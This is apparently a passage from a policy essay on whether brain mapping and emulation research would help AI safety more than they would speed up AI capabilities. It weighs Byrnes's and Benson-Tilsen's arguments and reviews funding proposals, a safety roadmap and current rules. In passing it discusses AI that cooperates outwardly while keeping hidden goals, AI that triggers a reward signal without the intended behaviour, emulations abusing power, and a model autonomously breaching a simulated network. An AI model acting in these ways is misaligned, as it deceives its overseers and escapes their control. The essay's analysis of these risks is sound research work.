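The twins in Zador and colleagues' plan are models built from wiring maps. Their date for the mouse twin looks optimistic because nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The Transmitter reports Stanford's schedule as five years from November 2026.

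If these dates hold, both forecasts will come true before any of the programmes finishes. Some results should come earlier, because Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute will build Stanford's model in stages and Astera Institute won't wait until the end to publish. But researchers then have to find a principle in the data, turn it into a program and show that it works in a large model. It took about fifty years to get from recordings of neurons in cats to convolutional networks dominating computer vision. The same path would be much faster with today's computers and budgets, but it would have to take less than three years to matter by Hassabis's date.

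Hassabis and Legg could be wrong, and both work for a company that is trying to build AGI. Legg himself estimates a 35 per cent chance that even minimal AGI won't arrive before 2028. If progress slowed for a decade, the brain programmes would have time to finish. Their results would also be more useful, because a long delay would suggest that current methods lack something brains have. Funding brain data to improve AI therefore makes sense mainly if AGI takes longer than these two expect.

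### What AI still lacks

McCaleb listed the missing abilities in February 2026, and ten months later some of the list's claims have held up better than others. The claim about long-term planning has weakened further. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (unrelated to the Astera Institute) on a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that the model broke in without help in every completed run, although nobody was defending the network. Breaking in required original research and many steps in the right order.

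McCaleb also wrote that AI fails in situations unlike its training data. That is still partly true. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Most of the mistakes involved vision.

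The claims about learning have held up better. Zador and colleagues note that developers work around the lack of continuous learning by letting a model look up documents or process more text at once, neither of which changes what the model itself knows. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples, but only after training on trillions of words. McCaleb's worry about keeping AI's goals aligned with human values also remains valid. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

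The workshop's list is also dated. Zador and colleagues say that AI can't tell what it doesn't know, and blame its basic design. But Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50 per cent. A gap this large between two commercial models suggests that developers can greatly reduce this fault without help from neuroscience. Zador and colleagues make a stronger point about robots, observing that the most capable one in a typical home is still a vacuum cleaner that bumps into the furniture.

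### AI as a neuroscientist

AI could speed up brain research. *Foundation and Large-Scale AI Models in Neuroscience* (2025) describes a shift towards large models that learn directly from raw brain signals. In brain mapping, Google's PATHFINDER reportedly already cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

How much time this saves depends on how much of a project is analysis. If analysis takes up a share *a* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, the time needed falls to

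(1 − *a*) + *a* / *s*

of what it was. With *a* at one half and *s* at 80, a ten-year project would still take about five years. Making the analysis infinitely fast would save only another three weeks or so. The rest of the time goes on surgery, scanning and waiting for animals to learn, none of which faster software does much to shorten. Stanford would still need its 14,000 hours in the scanner.

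AI might help more by supplying the missing theory. Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a clear pattern that nobody had explained in 150 years. In November 2026 mathematicians proved it with AI. A system that can do that might also find the rule hidden in a set of brain recordings. The microprocessor test would be a good way to find out. Researchers would need to use an unfamiliar chip, because the 6502's manual is probably in AI models' training data. Google's experiment with a simulated fish was a small version of such a test, and the AI system got the mechanism mostly right only once it had data on which neurons were connected. This suggests that better AI will make brain data more useful but won't make up for missing measurements.

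A proof is also easier to check than a theory of how the brain learns, because a computer can verify a proof within hours, while the theory has to be tested in new experiments on animals. An AI system that could work out how the cortex learns would already be an exceptional scientist, so its developers might find it quicker to have it invent better learning algorithms directly and test them on a computer than to wait for more brain recordings. They could still want the brain's method for its efficiency, because a company that already had AGI would save a great deal of money if it could run the system on 20 watts.

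## The safety debate: would brain data protect more than it accelerates?

If brain data did lead to more capable AI, the new systems might arrive before anyone knew how to make them safe. Some researchers therefore judge brain projects by a standard called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it in 2002, argued that governments can rarely stop a profitable technology permanently but can influence which technologies arrive first. For example, a government might fund better vaccines before funding research that makes viruses easier to engineer.

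It is hard to judge whether brain data would improve safety more than they would speed up AI capabilities, because the same brain contains the circuits that make a person clever and those that make a person kind.

### The order of discovery

Byrnes supports wiring maps partly because he expects them to reveal little about how to build AGI. His argument has four premises:

1. Some parts of the brain learn from experience, and a separate steering subsystem supplies their drives.
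2. Wiring maps help researchers understand the steering subsystem much more than they help with the cortex's learning algorithm.
3. Knowing how human social drives arise would help engineers give a brain-like AI good motives.
4. The later researchers reverse-engineer the cortex, the better.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likens the brain's learning parts to an artificial network that starts with random weights and improves with training. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes writes that some of the steering subsystem's drives concern other people, and he thinks friendship and morality develop from these drives.

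AI companies would know how to build a powerful learner if they had the cortex's algorithm, and an account of the steering subsystem would help them decide what goals to give it. If they got the algorithm first, people would soon be running brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

Byrnes thinks neuroscience is working in the wrong order. By his account, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for AI study the cortex and the other learning areas. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, but rarely how the brain decides what counts as a reward. AI companies have little reason to work on the second question, because they could build AGI without knowing how human drives work.

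### How well the premises hold

The division between learning and steering has some anatomical support. In 2023 the Allen Institute and its partners published an atlas that sorts the cells of the mouse brain into more than 5,000 clusters, with much more variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex. A learning system could plausibly grow by repeating similar circuits, whereas a collection of separate drives needs many specialised ones. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard found an example in 2014. Male mice that haven't mated often attack pups, but when the researchers switched on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, the males groomed the pups instead.

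The border is less sharp than the two names suggest. If Zador is right that animals inherit much of their ability, the cortex doesn't start out blank. Experience also changes some circuits in the hypothalamus. But Byrnes needs only a rough division, so this premise probably holds.

Byrnes's claim about wiring maps is harder to assess. He defends it in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the theory of AI safety and opposes much of this research. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten of them a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study first. A map of the cortex, by contrast, mostly records what one animal learned,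 and Byrnes adds that thousands of small studies have already measured the cortex's repeated circuits.

However, the steering subsystem may be the part of the brain that a wiring map describes worst. Neurons in the hypothalamus rely heavily on neuropeptides, which carry signals outside the wiring. Byrnes knows this and wants maps that show receptors as well as connections, which expansion microscopy could provide. But molecular labels can also mark synapses that have recently grown stronger, so a map detailed enough to explain an animal's drives might also reveal more about how its cortex learns.

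Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ even from a chimpanzee's, in which case mouse brain maps won't be enough. When he published the argument in 2023, he thought a complete primate connectome was at least possible in the 2020s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory behind the fly map replied that a mouse connectome might take about a decade and a primate one a few decades, and that AGI would come before emulation. The engineer's forecast looks better so far, since nobody has completed a mouse connectome.

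Even a full account of human drives might not make an AI safe. In the comments on *We need a field of reward function design*, a later essay by Byrnes, one reader objects that a very capable system trained hard to raise a single score tends towards extreme ways of raising it, however cleverly engineers design the score. Benson-Tilsen's deeper objection is that an AI that keeps learning and changing itself may lose its original values, and that researchers can't find out whether it will without studying how intelligence works.

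Byrnes replies that nobody asks for such a guarantee about the next generation of humans, and that a good disposition may be the most anyone can give an AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that children share human values because they are human, while engineers would have to create an AI's values from nothing. Benson-Tilsen is right about this difference, but it is also a reason to study drives, to find out what children inherit that makes them care about others.

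The last premise, that a later discovery is better, follows if people use the extra time to make AI safer. The difficulty is deciding how much time to give up for how much safety. A project is worth funding on these grounds if

*g* > *h* × *t*

where *g* is how much its safety findings raise the chance that AI turns out well, *t* is the number of years by which it brings AGI forward, and *h* is how much each extra year of preparation would raise the same chance. Benson-Tilsen gives a deliberately rough example, in which a project shortens a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years and raises the chance of solving alignment by 0.1 percentage points. That is a good trade only if an extra year is worth less than 0.05 points.

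Brain mapping would probably bring AGI forward by far less than that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay sceptical of emulation, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. That average could hide a small risk of a much larger speed-up, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing three years also averages about a day. Still, if an extra year is worth a whole percentage point, a day is worth only 0.003 points. A mapping project with even a slight chance of solving an important safety problem would be worth losing a day.

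### Five mammal brains for $150 million

IFP, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed proposal based on this reasoning, by Adam Marblestone, a co-founder of Convergent Research, and Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio. They want Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. A new focused research organisation would use the money to map five whole brains and make the data public. The proposal refers to five species but lists four, because two of the brains come from mice.

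| Animal | Why they chose it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mouse, one male and one female | Standard research animal | With one of each, differences between the sexes are hard to tell from differences between individuals |
| Prairie vole | Forms lasting pairs | Males that have paired attack strangers |
| Tree shrew | Closer to primates; highly territorial | Nearly four times as many neurons as a mouse |
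| Naked mole-rat | Lives in unusually cooperative colonies | Colonies attack outsiders |

In the first year, the organisation would install its microscopes and release a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres. The map of the male mouse would follow by the end of the second year, with cell types and main neurotransmitters labelled. The staff would label the reward circuits in the third year. In the fourth, they would add the other three species, and alignment researchers would search the maps for useful circuits at a public event. About $50 million would go on equipment and $100 million on running costs.

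That is $30 million per brain, which is plausible for a second or third mouse but optimistic for the first. The tree shrew makes that average even harder to meet because, with about 260 million neurons, it might cost as much as the other four brains together.

Companies train AI with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. This trains the model's outward behaviour, but Marblestone and Payne worry that it leaves its hidden goals unchanged. They compare such a model to a sociopath who cooperates without caring about anyone. They say a mammal's brain has several reward signals that sometimes compete, which helps keep any one impulse in check.

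A map is only the start of turning this into a training method. Suppose the vole map shows a pathway from cells that recognise a partner to cells that signal reward, which the mouse map lacks. Researchers would have to switch the pathway on and off in living voles to see whether it causes bonding. They would then record when it is active and how strongly, and engineers would build a similar signal into an AI's training. Finally, someone would have to check that the AI had become more cooperative, rather than better at triggering the signal.

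The history of vole research suggests how difficult the early steps are. For decades, many scientists thought that voles needed the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, to form pairs. In 2023 Devanand Manoli and colleagues reported that voles bred without the receptor paired normally. A wiring map might reveal other pathways that do the same job, which is a good reason to make one. But comparing a vole's map with a mouse's would also show hundreds of differences unrelated to bonding, and with only one brain from each species, it would be hard to tell which differences matter. A close relative that doesn't form pairs, such as the montane vole, would be a better comparison for the prairie vole than a mouse.

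A White House report from July 2026 recommends "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping mammal brains, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*. The report compares the idea to the Human Genome Project, which made genetic sequencing cheap, and suggests that partnerships between universities and industry could bring practical benefits.

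### Drives for a language model

Language models aren't built like brains, so it is unclear how much of this would carry over. An animal's drives shape its learning from birth, through signals such as touch, smell and hunger. A language model has no body and learns most of what it knows, including how kind and cruel people behave, by predicting text. Human ratings and other rewards come mainly in later training. Copying the vole's pathway into a language model would be hard even with a perfect map, because the model has nothing that corresponds to the smell of a partner.

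General principles might transfer better. For example, food becomes less rewarding as an animal eats, which limits how far it will go to get more. A company could train a model with rewards that shrink in the same way, and use several separate rewards instead of combining them into one score. Engineers can already test both ideas without a connectome. If rewards modelled on well-understood drives made language models no safer than ordinary training did, there would be less reason to spend $150 million looking for more drives.

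Byrnes makes a narrower claim than Marblestone and Payne. He is preparing for AGI that learns like a brain, and expects language models to stop improving before they reach AGI. If they keep improving, he thinks AGI will come so soon that no other research programme will matter. Marblestone and Payne present their maps as a guide for today's leading systems. Their claim would be more useful if true, but it has less support.

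*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adds that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from what people have written, so a brain map would add little knowledge of what people value. But someone can know what people value without caring about it, as a good swindler does. If drives can help language models, it is probably with motivation.

### The NeuroAI safety roadmap

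Mineault and colleagues examine eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer. Each aims at one or more of four goals: robustness (coping with unexpected situations), specification (doing what people intend), assurance (letting people check that a system works properly), and simulating a human mind along with whatever makes it safe. The last column of the table is a judgement based on what each method involves.

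| Proposal | Goal | Needs large new brain datasets? |
|---|---|---|
| Model the senses and copy their robustness | Robustness | Yes, recordings |
| Simulate brains and bodies together | Simulation | Yes, recordings and behaviour |
| Build detailed physical models of brains | Simulation | Yes, wiring maps and recordings |
| Build AI on models of human thinking | Simulation, assurance | No, mainly behaviour |
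| Tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Yes, mainly human recordings |
| Retrace the evolution of safe behaviour | Specification | Probably not |
| Infer the brain's reward functions | Specification | Partly; behaviour and species comparisons help |
| Use neuroscience methods to inspect AI | Assurance | No |

The roadmap orders its proposals from the most concrete engineering to the more conceptual, not by value. Inferring the brain's reward functions comes near the end, although it is the proposal closest to Byrnes's argument and, if he is right, one of the most important. Using neuroscience methods to inspect AI comes last, but researchers can do it now with data they already have.

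Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that improve safety while "not drastically increasing capability". This rule is sensible but loose, because it could allow a large increase that isn't drastic. Robustness is the hardest case, since an improvement that makes a car safer by helping it recognise pedestrians in fog would also make a military drone more effective. Methods for inspecting AI fit the rule better, though engineers can also use them to improve models.

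The proposals that need new data may produce it too late to help with AI safety. The roadmap estimates that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. It argues that better tools would benefit medicine even if they came too late for AI safety. This is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but it doesn't show that neuroscience is a good way to spend a limited safety budget. Several of the roadmap's authors, including Marblestone, Payne, Tolias and Zador, also have a stake in that question.

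The obvious objection to copying humans is that they aren't safe. They fight wars, favour their own groups and are easily manipulated. Mineault and colleagues agree, and add that copying an exemplary person wouldn't solve the problem, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. They propose copying only selected features, such as reliable perception, cooperation and the ability to understand what others think.

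Selective copying assumes that the good features can be separated from the bad ones, which may not always be possible. The prairie vole's loyalty to its partner develops along with its aggression towards strangers, and naked mole-rats cooperate with their own colony while attacking outsiders. If the same circuits produce both behaviours, an AI with a copy of them might be devoted to its users and hostile to everyone else. Comparing species is therefore more useful, since some animals may have one trait without the other, but engineers shouldn't copy a circuit just because it comes from a cooperative animal.

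### Emulated people as a safety strategy

Emulation copies a whole person, which avoids the need to pick out good features. Its supporters argue that people have long experience of judging other people. An accurate emulation of a kind person should be kind, and it would start with familiar abilities. Many emulations could work on AI safety at high speed, or governments could allow emulations and ban every other kind of AGI. An emulated person might also gradually increase their own intelligence.

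The main objection is that researchers would probably learn how to build some other AGI on the way to emulating a brain. To emulate a brain, they have to know which of its details matter, and that requires a good understanding of how it learns. Anyone with this understanding could write a simpler program that learns in the same way, without copying a particular person's brain. Byrnes accepts the objection, but thinks emulation could arrive almost as soon as the other AGI if researchers already had a complete map of a human brain when they worked out the learning algorithm. Even then, it would take great secrecy and luck.

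Benson-Tilsen expects the harm to start much earlier. An accurate emulation of a mouse's cortex wouldn't threaten anyone by itself, but an AI company could enlarge it and train it on other tasks. By this reasoning, solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad", because it would help AI companies without yet producing a trustworthy person. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning makes this worse, because it is easier to train an incomplete model to be useful than to make it human.

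The worry about partial emulations depends on their being better at something than existing AI. Current ones, such as the simulated fly, are not, and most can't learn. Benson-Tilsen says a human emulation accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model. The danger therefore comes mainly from an emulation that learns well, which nobody is close to building.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* focuses more on doubts about the benefits of emulation than on its possible harms. It estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months after AGI arrives, and more likely over a year, even with help from superintelligent AI. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors. At a middle estimate of 20,000, that would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 for a skilled human worker, and the emulation would think at most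 about five times as fast. The emulation also might not be trustworthy. Drugs and small genetic differences can change a personality, so slightly wrong learning rules could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". Even an accurate copy might abuse its position, because the ability to multiply and improve itself would give it far more power than anyone else.

In the essay's view, emulation would matter mainly if governments paused other AI development long enough for it to catch up. The essay puts the chance of a world in which they do so and emulations are useful at 1 per cent. In that world, having emulations before the pause collapsed might reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and spending $100 million now would make that about 0.3 per cent more likely. The expected benefit is

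0.003 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points

or about 1 chance in 330,000. The same money would bring AGI forward by about a day, which the essay treats as negligible. But if an extra year of preparation is worth one percentage point, losing a day costs about nine times as much as the expected benefit. All these inputs are guesses. They do show that emulation research can fail the test of differential technology development even when its effect on AI progress is tiny.

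Some of the benefits might come without an emulation. A reader of *Digital people could make AI safer* thinks there is only a small chance that emulated people will arrive before AGI, but suggests that the research could be useful earlier, for example through better brain-computer interfaces. Maps of the steering subsystem are a stronger example, because they address a problem AI developers have.

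### Astera, Flourish and open publication

Byrnes's argument in favour of brain data applies to only some of it. Experiments that follow synapses while an animal learns could reveal much more about the cortex's algorithm than a map does, so by his own reasoning a cautious funder should be least willing to speed them up.

Two well-funded groups want to turn knowledge of the brain into AI. Astera's neuroscientists will share what they learn with its AGI team. A neuroscientist at the start-up Flourish, quoted by Benson-Tilsen, hopes to collect data at the nano, micro and meso scales to help discover the brain's core algorithm. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish's investors include the venture arm of Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. Both groups therefore have people ready to use a discovery about learning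 as soon as somebody makes one.

Astera's neuroscientists may never discover the brain's learning rule, especially as they aren't mainly studying how the brain learns. But a useful learning rule might fit on one page. Once Astera published it, any laboratory could try it within days, and nobody could take it back. An account of human drives would take longer to use, because engineers would still have to decide which drives an AI should have and how to test them. Publishing both openly and equally fast could therefore help capabilities sooner than safety.

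Astera argues that brain-like AI would be easier to align. McCaleb writes that the principles of biological intelligence could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". This has some merit, since networks trained on monkey recordings made more human-like choices, and people may find it easier to predict a system that divides the world into the same objects as they do. But a system can perceive the world as people do and still want something terrible, like Marblestone and Payne's sociopath, who has a human cortex. Neither Tsao's nor George's published plans focus on the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects to find the source of human kindness. Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to combine reinforcement learning with search, which he has called "a terrifying way to build AGI".

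McCaleb argues that open research is good for progress on AGI, but he doesn't claim that it is safer. That progress is what worries Benson-Tilsen. There is a separate safety case for openness. Outside researchers could look for dangers in published work, and no single company would control a powerful method. Secrecy also fails easily, because scientists change jobs and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try. These are good reasons to publish tools, maps of the steering subsystem and most recordings. They are weaker reasons to publish a learning rule that clearly beats current methods, because even a few months' delay would give safety researchers a chance to study it first.

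Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both distrust researchers' reassurances, though to different degrees. Benson-Tilsen notes that people have often promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little acceleration, with bad results, and would start from a strong presumption against such projects. Byrnes agrees that the record is poor, and says that nearly everyone he knows of who is developing the most dangerous kinds of new AI sincerely believes the work will help safety. But he thinks funders still have to judge each case, because refusing every project would also block the research that alignment needs. A funder could consistently judge wiring maps of the hypothalamus case by case, as Byrnes suggests, while applying Benson-Tilsen's strong presumption against a project to emulate the cortex.

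### What current rules cover

No major law, funder's rule or AI company policy seems to treat brain data as a source of dangerous AI capabilities. Privacy laws protect the people whose brains researchers record, so they don't cover recordings from mice. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, regardless of the data. It also requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, which might reveal that a company had used brain recordings. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly set limits based on what a trained model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

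Since 2025, an American rule on bulk personal data has restricted transfers to China and five other countries, including health data on more than 10,000 Americans. The presidential order behind the rule warned that those countries could use such data to improve their AI. But the rule limits who can receive the data and doesn't address whether anyone should collect them. Stanford's planned scans of about 100 people would also fall far below the 10,000-person threshold for health data.

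Since 2012 the US government has required reviews of some federally funded research on dangerous pathogens, because the findings could help someone cause harm. Brain research has no equivalent, and its funders mostly encourage data sharing and work relevant to AI. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* reports that the initiative has made advancing NeuroAI one of its four priorities for the next decade, and NIH generally expects the researchers it funds to share their data. A review like the one for pathogens would be excessive for most brain projects, but a funder could ask applicants, before the work begins, whether their results might reveal a better learning rule and who would decide when to publish it.
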